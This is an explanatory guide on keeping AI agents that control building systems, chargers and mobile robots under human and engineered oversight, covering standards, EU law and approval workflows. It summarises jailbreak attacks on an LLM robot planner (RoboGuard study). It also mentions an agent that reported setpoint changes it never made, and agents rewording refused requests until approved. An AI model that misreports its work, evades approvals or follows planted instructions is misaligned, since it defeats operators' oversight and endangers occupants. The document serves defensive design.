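Great Britain already requires random delays for most new home and workplace car chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must by default wait a random time of up to 600 seconds whenever it would start charging or change its power. It draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second, and must be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. With delays spread over those 30 minutes, the 200 MW in the example would rise by less than 7 MW a minute.

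The delay does not apply if the owner cancels it, if another system has already added an equivalent one, or if the charger is providing a service that helps balance the grid. The last exception is necessary because some of those services must respond within seconds.

*The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), a UK government draft whose consultation closed in February 2026, would extend the delay to heat pumps, other electric heating and home batteries. Cancelling the delay would affect only that occasion. The draft also requires appliances to keep doing their main job without a network connection, and to override any signal that would endanger people or property. BEAMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, said that the rules could not be implemented in their current form and called for targeted adjustments to keep costs down for consumers.

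Companies that control many appliances pose a further risk, because one intruder could switch them all on or off. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Large Load Controllers* (2026) acknowledges that these companies have no statutory cyber security requirements yet. A bill before Parliament would create some for any organisation that can control 300 MW or more, such as an operator of 6,000 public chargers rated at 50 kW each. The department counts the maximum power of all the appliances, even if they never normally run at the same time, because an intruder could make them do so.

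The threshold applies to each organisation separately. If a thousand owners each run their own agent and all the agents respond to the same price, no single organisation controls the combined load, however large it is. Random delay still works in this case because each owner can apply it without knowing about the others.

At the illustrative site, the gateway approves the energy agent's command, then adds the delay, which it sets with an ordinary random-number generator. The agent does not choose the delay because copies of one language model may favour the same few "random" numbers. The gateway also caps the site's total demand at a level agreed with the network operator, and starts large loads one after another so that the load on the building's own supply does not jump by 200 kW at once. It does not delay commands that protect people or equipment, such as restarting the server room's cooling.

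## Setting limits for mobile robots

A mobile robot can hit someone within a second, whereas a bad setpoint usually takes minutes to do harm, so the robot's braking cannot depend on a response from a gateway, a network or a language model. Robot makers therefore divide control into layers and assign collision prevention to the fastest and simplest layer.

### Four layers of control

| Layer | What it decides | Typical response time |
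|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which errands to run, and in what order | Seconds to minutes |
| Fleet manager | Which robot takes a job, its route, and who waits at a junction | About a second |
| Navigation | How the robot steers around a chair | Tenths of a second |
| Safety scanner and brakes | Whether the robot must stop | A few tenths of a second at most |

Suppose a parcel for the third floor arrives at the illustrative site's reception. The agent reads the delivery note and requests the errand. The fleet manager, ordinary software that directs all six robots, gives the job to the nearest free robot and keeps the others out of the lift. The robot's own navigation software steers it around a chair. When someone steps out of an office, a laser scanner detects a leg inside the robot's safety zone, the area that must be clear while the robot moves. A separate safety controller then applies the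 brakes, regardless of any commands from the other three layers. The scanner is "safety-rated", which means, among other things, that it checks itself and stops the robot if it finds a fault.

Fleet managers and robots from different makers need a common way to exchange messages. The German automotive association VDA publishes one, the *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control*, which carries jobs to the robots and status data back. The current version, VDA (2026), also has standard error types and operating modes. Its "zones" are areas on the site map, and whoever writes the agent's permissions has to distinguish them from safety zones, because shrinking a safety zone can injure someone, while closing part of the map to robots only delays parcels.

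### Why braking has to stay on the robot

The distance a robot needs to stop depends on its speed *v*, its reaction time *t* and its deceleration *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

At 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², this gives:

0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m

If the robot had to wait two seconds for an agent's answer, it would travel 3 m before it began braking and stop after 3.75 m. The answer would also be out of date. Du and Chan point out that a model's output reflects the data it had when it started, so the agent would be assessing a stretch of corridor the robot had already crossed.

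Faster models will shorten the delay, but an agent would still depend on a network connection and could misread an image or obey text planted in a message. The scanner only compares a measured distance with a limit.

The 1.2 m applies only at the assumed deceleration. If a heavy load or a wet floor halves it, the robot needs 1.95 m. Under ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range at which its scanner detects people, according to ANSI, the US standards body. The facilities team should test this with the heaviest permitted load on the most slippery floor.

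A person walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s also covers almost 1.6 m in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop. Counting the distance the robot itself travels in that time, the scanner has to detect the person about 2.8 m away for the robot to be stationary when they meet.

Slowing down greatly shortens the stopping distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 0.75 m/s the robot stops in 0.41 m. Many robots therefore switch to a smaller safety zone at low speed, which lets them through narrow doorways. The safety controller must choose the zone from the measured wheel speed, never from the speed that the agent or the navigation software requested. A robot using a 0.5 m zone while actually moving at 1.5 m/s would hit a person standing in its way.

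### Emergency, protective and controlled stops

| Stop | What triggers it | What the robot does | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person presses the red button | Brakes at once and stays stopped while the button is latched | A trained person beside the robot |
| Protective stop | The scanner detects something, or the safety system finds a fault | Brakes at once but remembers its errand | The robot itself once the way is clear; a trained person after a fault or a collision |
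| Controlled stop | An operator, the fleet manager or the agent orders it | Slows down normally and parks | Whoever ordered it, or an operator |

The restart procedure for the emergency stop comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Under its general rules on stopping, releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. Those rules don't cover the travel of mobile machines, which have separate braking rules. But the procedure suits a mobile robot just as well, because the robot may have no sensor that can detect the problem that made someone press the button, such as a coat caught in a wheel.

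The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a protective stop if this creates no hazard. If staff had to reset a robot every time someone crossed its path, they would soon reset it without looking. At the illustrative site, the robot waits until its safety zone has been clear for three seconds before restarting.

The agent may end only a controlled stop that it ordered itself. It cannot reset the other two, because a camera may not show a hand under the load or a person lying behind the robot. The regulation defines the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine as a person, and even that person may start the machine remotely only if they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The site is stricter and requires someone to walk to the robot after an emergency stop.

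### Where a stopped robot is dangerous

Braking protects the person in front of the robot, but the stopped robot may then endanger others.

| Place or state | Danger | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Fire exit or exit corridor | The robot blocks people who are leaving | Robots may pass through but never wait there |
| Lift | The robot keeps the lift out of use, or traps someone behind it | Robots ride alone, and only if the landing at the other end is clear |
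| Fire-door opening | The door cannot close, and smoke spreads | A robot enters only if there is room for it on the far side |
| Raised load | The load tips over or sinks onto someone | Robots travel with the load lowered, and the lifting gear holds it without power |

Despite these dangers, the scanner should stay on everywhere, because a robot still has to stop if someone steps in front of it in a fire-door opening. The precautions make such stops rarer and shorter. For instance, the fleet manager lets a robot enter the opening only when its way out is clear.

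Robots will still sometimes stop in the wrong place, because a robot brakes wherever it is when its scanner develops a fault or someone presses its emergency button. Staff on every floor therefore need to know how to release the brakes by hand and push the robot aside. The team should check that one person can do this when the robot is fully loaded.

### What the agent may command

| Command | Class | Reason |
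|---|---|---|
| Send a robot to an approved destination | Act and report | The obstacle stop protects people on the way |
| Change the order of waiting errands | Act alone | A parcel arrives late |
| Lower the speed limit or close a corridor to robots | Act and report | Robots are delayed, and staff need to know why |
| Park a robot in the nearest bay | Act and report | The bays are places where stopping is safe |
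| Raise a speed above the team's limit | No access | The robot may no longer stop within its safety zone |
| Change safety zones or scanner settings | No access | The robot may fail to detect a person |
| Reset an emergency or protective stop | No access | Someone may be touching the robot |
| Release the brakes or select maintenance mode | No access | The robot could roll, or move without its usual protection |

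The gateway checks the permitted commands like any others, and the robots' network accepts errands only from the fleet manager. The list of destinations matters because a scanner that sweeps a level plane near the floor can miss a tabletop at chest height or a step down. The team has walked the approved routes to check for both hazards.

The fleet manager also limits how many robots can be in one area. Six robots at reception would block the entrance, so the manager allows no more than two there at once.

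If the agent closes a corridor because a technician is working there on a ladder, the closure should stay in force until an operator lifts it. If it expired like an ordinary lease, robots could return before the technician has finished.

### A fire alarm at the illustrative site

The fire alarm panel signals the fleet manager over a dedicated wire, so the response does not depend on the agent or the gateway. The fleet manager cancels every errand and rejects new ones. Robots already in a safe place stop there. The others drive to the nearest parking bay at no more than 0.5 m/s, with their scanners active. Every point on a route is within 20 m of a bay on the same side of the fire doors, so the drive takes at most 40 seconds if nobody is in the way.

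| Robot | Where it is when the alarm sounds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On its charger | Stays there |
| 2 | In a bay beside the workshop | Stays there |
| 3 | In an exit corridor, 12 m from a bay | Drives to the bay in 24 seconds |
| 4 | In a fire-door opening | Clears the opening, then parks on the side it has reached |
| 5 | In the lift | Rides to the floor where the lifts gather in a fire, leaves and parks beside the landing |
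| 6 | In the workshop, holding a crate at shelf height | Stays put and holds the crate until a person lowers it |

People on their way out will walk in front of robot 3, and it has to stop each time. If it hasn't reached its bay after two minutes, it pulls over to the wall and stays there. The fleet manager shows the positions of all six robots on a screen at the fire panel, where the fire service can see them.

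Stopping every robot on the spot would be simpler and keep robots from moving among hurrying people. This rule is better where corridors are wide enough for a crowd to pass a stopped robot. The illustrative site has narrow corridors, so its rule allows some movement in the first minute. The site's fire safety adviser, not the robot supplier, should choose the rule.

The fire may also cut the network. Each robot therefore stores the map of bays and falls back to the same rules whenever it loses contact with the fleet manager for ten seconds, whether or not there is a fire.

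When the alarm ends, the robots stay stopped because people are coming back through the same corridors. An operator walks the routes, checks each robot and readmits it. The agent then has to request the errands again, since some parcels may have moved.

### What the standards and EU law require

ISO 3691-4 is the standard that most closely fits the robots at the illustrative site. It covers machines including autonomous mobile robots and automated guided vehicles (ISO, 2023). Besides the link between brakes and scanner, ANSI describes a requirement that brakes engage when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The standard excludes remotely controlled trucks, so a site that wanted people to drive its robots by joystick would need to assess that use separately.

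ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, a term it uses for arms that move tools or parts. Part 1 is for the maker of the arm and part 2 for whoever builds it into a working installation. The standard becomes relevant when someone mounts an arm on a mobile robot. The scanner may detect nothing on the floor while the arm reaches out over it, so the team has to assess the two machines together.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The Machinery Regulation is binding, and it applies from 20 January 2027. Dealers may go on selling machines that reached the market under the old rules before that date. Several of its requirements bear directly on agents:

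- An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone is giving it orders remotely.
- It must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk calls for it.
- Its control system must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither operators nor the machine itself, while it is learning, may change settings in a way that could create a hazard.
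- If the power or the network fails, the machine must still be able to stop and must not drop what it is holding.

The first requirement makes the separation between the agent and the brakes a legal obligation. The regulation is less clear about routine jobs. It allows the remote supervisory function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and does not specify how a fleet manager's job orders relate to that limit. The European Commission's guide may clarify this, but IBF Solutions reports that only draft chapters are available and that their content may change.

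These duties fall on manufacturers. A site can legally become a manufacturer by making a "substantial modification" to a machine, which includes a change to its software. The manufacturer must not have planned for the change, and the change must create or increase a risk that requires new protective devices tied into the machine's safety controls, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough. Connecting an agent that only requests errands through the fleet manager should not meet that test. Letting the agent send out robots with overhanging loads could meet it if the robots then needed extra scanners.

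The regulation also determines who checks a safety function. Manufacturers may assess conventional devices for detecting people themselves if they follow recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning are on a stricter list, and the European Parliament describes outside assessment as compulsory for them. An approved body must examine the design, the individual machine or the manufacturer's quality system.

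The scope of "self-evolving" is disputed. The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning after installation. Intertek, which sells testing and certification, argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a model trained beforehand may count if it adapts during operation. A buyer can avoid the uncertainty by asking for the outside assessment of any camera system that uses machine learning to decide when a robot stops. An agent that assigns errands isn't in this category because it performs no safety function.

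Under the EU's original AI Act, a machine with an AI safety component would have had to meet the technical requirements of both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moves machinery to the part of the AI Act where the Act's technical requirements do not apply directly (Council of the European Union, 2026). The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until recognised machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

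EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, dates the change to 27 July 2026 in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It says the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Outside assessors may therefore have to judge machine-learning safety functions for about a year and a half before the AI requirements are in place. The general safety requirements apply throughout.

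### RoboGuard, a separate checker for robot plans

A scanner stops a robot from running into someone, but it cannot recognise a harmful errand. If a language model sends a robot to park in front of an emergency exit, every metre of the journey may be free of obstacles. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a checker called RoboGuard for plans of this kind. It works in two stages:

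1. A second language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, together with a description of the robot and its current map. It never receives the user's messages, so nobody can mislead it through them. It turns the rules into precise ones for this place, for example "never go to region 7" if region 7 is an emergency exit.
2. Ordinary software compares the plan with those rules step by step. If the plan satisfies them all, the robot carries it out. If not, the software substitutes behaviour that does.

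The team tested RoboGuard on a planner that used GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, including requests to block an exit, enter a keep-out area and collide with a person, and tried them in three kinds of simulated environments. They then repeated part of the test on a wheeled robot. The table shows how often the harmful plans got through.

| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
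|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, attacker who can see inside RoboGuard | Not measured | 5.2% |
| Real robot, plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Real robot, attack prepared in advance | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard also allowed all the safe errands. The planner's own training stopped nearly all the unsafe requests that were stated plainly but hardly any of the attacks, so RoboGuard's separate check helped mostly against deliberate attempts to misuse the robot.

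The 0% rate on the real robot comes from only 35 harmful requests. If the true rate were the 2.3% found in simulation, and the attempts were independent, all 35 would fail about 44% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the lower rate on the real robot to harder scenarios in the simulation.

RoboGuard's second stage has been proved to always produce a plan that satisfies the rules. The proof does not cover the first stage, where a model writes the rules and can leave one out. The failures came from that stage. In some cases, the model had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model missed more, and the share of successful attacks in simulated office buildings rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Newer models would probably write better rules, but only for things on the map. If the map does not mark a door as an emergency exit, RoboGuard has no basis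 for a rule to keep it clear.

The physical test used a single robot, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent directs a fleet. Two robots can each have a safe plan and still block a corridor together. A fleet therefore needs a check on the combined plan, which the fleet manager performs at the illustrative site.

That site has little need for a model to write its rules, because its exits, fire doors and bays stay where they are. The team can mark them on the map once, and the fleet manager can enforce the limits without a model. A checker like RoboGuard is more useful for robots that do varied work in places that change, where nobody can list every hazard beforehand. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that such a checker may need as broad an understanding of safety as the robot has of its tasks, and treats this as unsolved. The robot could instead ask a person whenever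 it is unsure, but the same paper warns that too many requests can overwhelm operators and add delay.

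## Keeping people in authority over high-consequence actions

Robots that ask a person when they are unsure, and commands in the "ask first" class, both need someone with the time, knowledge and authority to answer. Government agencies recommend this kind of human control for AI in operational technology generally, but the law requires it for far fewer systems.

### What government agencies advise

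In their December 2025 principles, CISA and eight other agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and the delays AI systems can introduce. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should record the AI under its own identity.

The word "limit" leaves room for judgment. NSA (2025), one of the nine agencies, summarises the advice as keeping a person in the loop for critical decisions. By that summary, an agent could adjust an office setpoint by itself. The full guidance also depends on the AI's job. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can handle them through the site's existing procedure for approving changes. If it updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds or independent sensor readings to trigger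 human involvement. The illustrative site goes further and gives agents no access to control logic.

The guidance is voluntary and changes no legal duties, but an operator can make parts of it binding by contract. For example, the agencies suggest that contracts with suppliers state the conditions for switching AI features on or off, and let the operator do the switching. This matters most for equipment that comes with AI built in, because the operator might otherwise have to ask the supplier to turn the AI off.

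### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight cover only "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it misbehaves;
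- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Because an agent's commands can stay in force after its program ends, the stop button also has to start the fallback.

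Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so a system that acts by itself under supervision can comply without a person approving every command. The provider may build the oversight measures into the product or specify them for the customer to carry out. Another article requires the customer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a night guard with no permission to switch the agent off would not qualify.

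### Which building systems count as high-risk

A building or utility system can count as high-risk in two main ways. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the dates for the duties, which it postponed because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Route | Condition | Example of a safety component | Duties apply from |
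|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The AI is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | A fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre | 2 December 2027 |
| Product | The AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment | A system that times lift doors and detects obstacles | 2 August 2028 |

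Machinery, including mobile robots, now follows the Machinery Regulation instead.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component". A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The comfort agent at the illustrative site fails the first test, because the amending law says that comfort, convenience and efficiency are not safety functions. The second test can still apply to a product sold as an energy saver. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the lift-door system as an example, because a malfunction could injure someone even if the system's purpose is efficiency. An agent that controlled the workshop's fume extraction to save electricity could qualify in the same way. It would be high-risk only if it also met the other conditions of one of the routes.

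According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat an AI system in the infrastructure category as high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that governments give to providers of essential services. This condition excludes many buildings, so the same safety component could be high-risk at a district heating company but not in an office block.

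The line is less clear for systems that advise people. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. But it excludes anomaly detection if a human operator checks the results and the software only adds to the information available. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not rule out a high-risk classification. Another firm, Arthur Cox, reports that the draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so a supplier may not avoid the duties by dividing a safety job among several agents.

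The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the EU AI Act but are not law. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July.

Systems already in use get further relief. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. Replacing an agent's underlying language model might be such a change, so an operator should ask the supplier before relying on the exemption. McCann FitzGerald notes that public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older infrastructure systems into compliance.

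If the illustrative site were in the EU, its comfort and energy agents would probably fall outside Article 14. Like every organisation that uses AI at work, the operator would still have to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Fire codes and workplace safety law would also apply. Within those rules, the operator would mostly decide for itself which commands need approval.

### What an approval request should show

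Suppose the site has agreed to draw no more than 400 kW from the grid. On a hot day, the energy agent forecasts that demand will exceed that limit, and at 13:40 it asks to let the whole building warm slightly.

| Field | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Command | Raise the cooling setpoint by 1.5 °C in all 120 zones from 14:00 to 16:00 |
| Reason | Forecast demand is 430 kW at 14:30 |
| Predicted effect | Demand falls by about 40 kW; most rooms warm from 23 to 24.5 °C |
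| Alternative | Pause car charging until 16:00, which saves 50 kW and warms nobody |
| Deadline | 14:00 |
| If nobody answers | Setpoints stay as they are; the gateway pauses car charging if demand reaches 390 kW |

The operator would probably pause the charging. Without that alternative, the only choices would seem to be letting the building get warmer or breaking the agreement.

The gateway, not the agent, should fill in the command, the present values and the predicted effect, because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. The plant agent, for example, reported setpoint changes it had never made. The agent supplies the reason and suggests the alternative, and the screen labels both as the agent's text. The operator also needs a way to check the facts. CISA recommends training staff to compare AI output with other evidence, such as separate sensors or their own senses. Here, the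 operator can look at the supply meter.

An approval covers only the exact command shown to the operator. If the agent changes the value from 1.5 °C to 2 °C, it has to ask again. The gateway repeats its checks just before it sends the command, because a fire alarm or a failed chiller may have changed the situation since the operator approved it.

After an operator refuses a request, the gateway blocks similar requests for the same equipment for four hours unless the operator lifts the block. Without the block, the agent could keep rewording its request until someone in a hurry approved it.

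### Missed deadlines and second approvals

If nobody has answered halfway to the deadline, the gateway alerts a second person. If nobody answers by the deadline, it treats the request as refused and discards any later answer. The agent must never take silence as consent, since the operator may be asleep, in a lift or dealing with a more serious problem.

The local controller should start urgent protective actions, such as cooling an overheating server room, by following fixed rules rather than waiting for a request. The agent can notify the technician.

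Some decisions need two people. Article 14 requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that identifies individuals by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The illustrative site requires two people to raise the server-room setpoint, because a facilities operator knows the state of the cooling and the server manager knows which work is running. Widening an agent's limits also needs two people, because a mistake there affects every later command.

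The second person adds little protection if they copy the first. If each person misses 20% of bad requests, both miss the same request 4% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when the second always agrees with the first. The gateway therefore hides the first person's answer until the second person has answered.

One person should be able to stop an action. An operator at a BMS screen or at the gateway can overrule an agent without its cooperation, and doesn't have to give a reason until afterwards. The override controls also have to work when the agent's own screen is down, so a technician can switch the air-handling units to manual at the equipment.

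### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose the agents send 120 approval requests an hour and each takes two minutes to judge:

120 × 2 = 240 minutes of work an hour

This would keep four operators constantly busy. The site would need at least five, because requests arrive unevenly and four fully occupied people could never clear a backlog.

Now suppose the team sorts the commands first. Ninety of the 120 are small changes to office setpoints, which the agent can make alone. Another 24 are robot errands or supply-air changes, which it can make and report. The remaining six, or 5%, need approval:

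6 × 2 = 12 minutes of work an hour

One operator can handle six requests and still do other work, but not if the deadlines are too short. If all six arrive together and each takes two minutes to answer, the last is answered after twelve minutes. With a five-minute deadline, four of the six would lapse.

Control rooms have long had a similar problem with alarms. Two widely used guides are ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users. Under both guides, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator. The maximum manageable rate in ISA-18.2 is about two every ten minutes, and more than ten in that time counts as a flood.

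| Approval requests | Average in ten minutes | Compared with the alarm guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 an hour | 20 | Twice the threshold for a flood |
| 6 an hour | 1 | At the acceptable level |

Even six requests an hour would use up the operator's allowance before any alarm sounded, so the team should count alarms and requests together. The guidance is only a rough comparison, because some alarms need a single keystroke, while an approval may require weighing a forecast and an alternative. Moving commands to a looser class just to shorten the queue is no solution, because the commands remain just as dangerous.

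Alarms at Nvidia's Voyager building demanded attention well above these levels. Honeywell's technology chief told Lichtenberg that 90% to 95% of the alarms in the security and access-control system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift were clearing them. Honeywell trained an AI model to separate real alarms from false ones and reports up to 90% fewer unnecessary alerts from the building management system. Both figures come from the seller, and they cannot be read as a before-and-after comparison because they concern different systems.

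If 950 of 1,000 alarms are false and a filter of this kind removes 90% of the false ones, staff see 95 false alarms and 50 real ones. Real alarms then make up about a third of what they see instead of a twentieth, so they are more likely to take each one seriously. But if the filter also hides two of the real alarms, nobody responds to those two.

Operators at Voyager can open each alarm the system has classified and mark whether they agree. This is useful, but spot checks usually miss rare mistakes. In the example, the filter hides 857 alarms, and a random check of 50 has only an 11% chance of including either of the two real ones. A buyer should ask how many real alarms a filter hides as well as how many false ones it removes. Staff can also test the filter by forcing a door open and seeing whether the alarm reaches them.

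### Whether people catch an agent's mistakes

An operator with enough time may still approve a bad request. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while others had only the instruments. The aid occasionally missed an event that the instruments showed. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, compared with 97% for students without it. Students also often followed the aid's advice when the instruments contradicted it.

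The participants were not trained operators, and the aid was far simpler than a language model, so the percentages will not carry over to a control room. But the experiment suggests that the approval screen could be improved by showing the readings first and, for a sample of requests, having operators state what they would do before they see the agent's proposal. This takes longer, which is another reason to keep the number of requests small.

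Programming provides some of the best data on how people respond to agents' requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To judge an approver, a site has to know how many bad requests that person approved.

Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can suit programming, where people can usually undo a bad edit. It works poorly for unlocking a door at night, because a thief may be inside before anyone steps in.

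People can also lose the skills they need to take over. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position or recognising a failed instrument. Similarly, a building technician might still be able to operate valves by hand but have trouble working out which one to adjust.

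Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in medicine. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other examinations. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

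CISA argues that keeping people involved in decisions also keeps them trained, but that depends on what they do. Approving a finished proposal gives little practice in diagnosing a fault, so operators should sometimes work out the answer themselves. They may also need this skill for much longer than an outage. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), the head of the industrial security company Dragos asks what would happen if a market collapse made an AI product unavailable overnight. A site that relied on the product might then have to manage without the agent for months.

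### Approval or bounded autonomy?

Some researchers have concluded from findings like these that human approval is the wrong safeguard. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a related concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot always see how a model reached its result.

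One alternative is bounded autonomy, in which the operator sets firm limits in advance, ordinary software enforces them, and the agent acts within them without asking. Its supporters can point out that software enforces the limits at any hour and as strictly on the hundredth command as on the first, while people may be too slow, too tired or absent.

The arguments for keeping a person in the decision are accountability and the need to handle events that nobody foresaw. CISA states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", and an agent cannot take over that responsibility. Lee warns that many industrial organisations already cannot establish what went wrong after an incident, and that autonomous decisions will make this harder. Lee's company sells monitoring for such systems, but the concern is reasonable. A person can also notice things that no limit covers, such as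 a technician's toolbox inside an open duct.

Accountability is a weaker argument for having an operator approve each request than it first appears. If an operator receives 120 requests an hour and has two minutes to answer each one, blaming that operator for a bad approval does little to make the site safer. It would be fairer to blame the managers who set the workload. Someone is still accountable under bounded autonomy, provided a named person signs the limits and has the power to change them.

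The argument from unforeseen events is stronger, because limits cover only the dangers somebody thought of. But it supports human involvement only where a person has information the software lacks and enough time to use it. Whether a person has both varies across three cases at the illustrative site.

If a damper in air-handling unit 2 slams shut while the fan is at full speed, the pressure could split the duct within ten seconds. An operator who needs two minutes to judge a request cannot help, and an agent may also be too late. A pressure switch wired to the fan stops it in less than a second. People are too slow to handle this fault, but the remedy is a simple safety device rather than a more autonomous agent. A person should then inspect the damper and decide when to restart the fan, because an automatic restart could repeat the damage.

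At 02:00, a sensor at an unstaffed site detects water under a third-floor kitchen. A pipe is losing 15 litres a minute, and the duty technician is 40 minutes away. If the agent waits for the technician, 600 litres will reach the floors below. If it can close the kitchen's water valve within a minute, the loss is about 15 litres. The worst result of a false alarm is a kitchen without water until morning, provided the valve does not also feed the sprinklers. The team can therefore approve this action in advance and let the agent act and report. Fixed logic could close the valve just as well, but the agent might also help by comparing the sensor reading with the water meter and telling the technician which tools to bring.

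That same night, a courier without a visitor code asks the reception agent to open the main entrance. The request goes to the security officer on call, and if nobody answers, the door stays locked from the outside. Delaying a parcel is acceptable. The building is empty in both cases, so the absence of staff does not by itself justify letting the agent act alone. The agent can close the valve because doing so is safe even if its reasoning is wrong, but opening the door for the wrong reason may not be safe.

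When the fire alarm sounds, fixed systems operate the exit doors and smoke control without anyone's approval. This is a reason to set limits in advance. But the plan may not suit the actual fire, for example if smoke fills the staircase that most people use, or if someone who cannot walk downstairs is waiting on the fifth floor. The fire officer needs the authority to change the smoke control and redirect people, and needs physical controls at the fire panel that work without the BMS.

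The agents can help by gathering information, for example by listing which doors have opened in the last five minutes or which smoke detectors triggered first. They should give the time of each reading. They should not declare a floor empty, because badge records miss visitors and people who followed a colleague through a door. If an agent's list conflicts with a warden's report, the officer should have someone check the floor if it is safe.

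## Testing the system and widening an agent's authority

After setting up the limits, the fallback and the approval rules, the operator has to test whether they work at this site and whether the agent makes good decisions within them. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. An agent needs further stages in the live plant, because it can be useful long before it has write access to any device.

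### Stages of authority

| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on at the illustrative site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Commands a simulated building through a copy of the gateway | It has handled a summer week, a winter week and every fault on the team's list, and no barred command got through |
| 2. Test bench | Commands real controllers with no building equipment attached | Every controller falls back in the calculated time, and every command reaches the intended point |
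| 3. Observation | Reads live data and logs the commands it would have sent | Four weeks of logs contain no harmful command, and the team can explain where the agent and the operators disagreed |
| 4. Advice | Suggests commands, which operators check and enter | In another four weeks, operators reject fewer than 5% of suggestions, none of them as harmful |
| 5. Bounded action | Changes cooling setpoints in ten offices | Three months pass without a harmful command, and the offices do at least as well as ten similar ones without the agent |
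| 6. Wider action | Controls more zones, then one more type of command at a time | None; the agent's role expires every 90 days unless the team renews it |

The durations are examples, and operators of a site with harsh winters may want stage 5 to include a winter. Finding mistakes takes the least effort in the first two stages. CISA notes that simple, low-fidelity tests can be repeated faster, and that virtual controllers speed up the work where physical effects don't matter.

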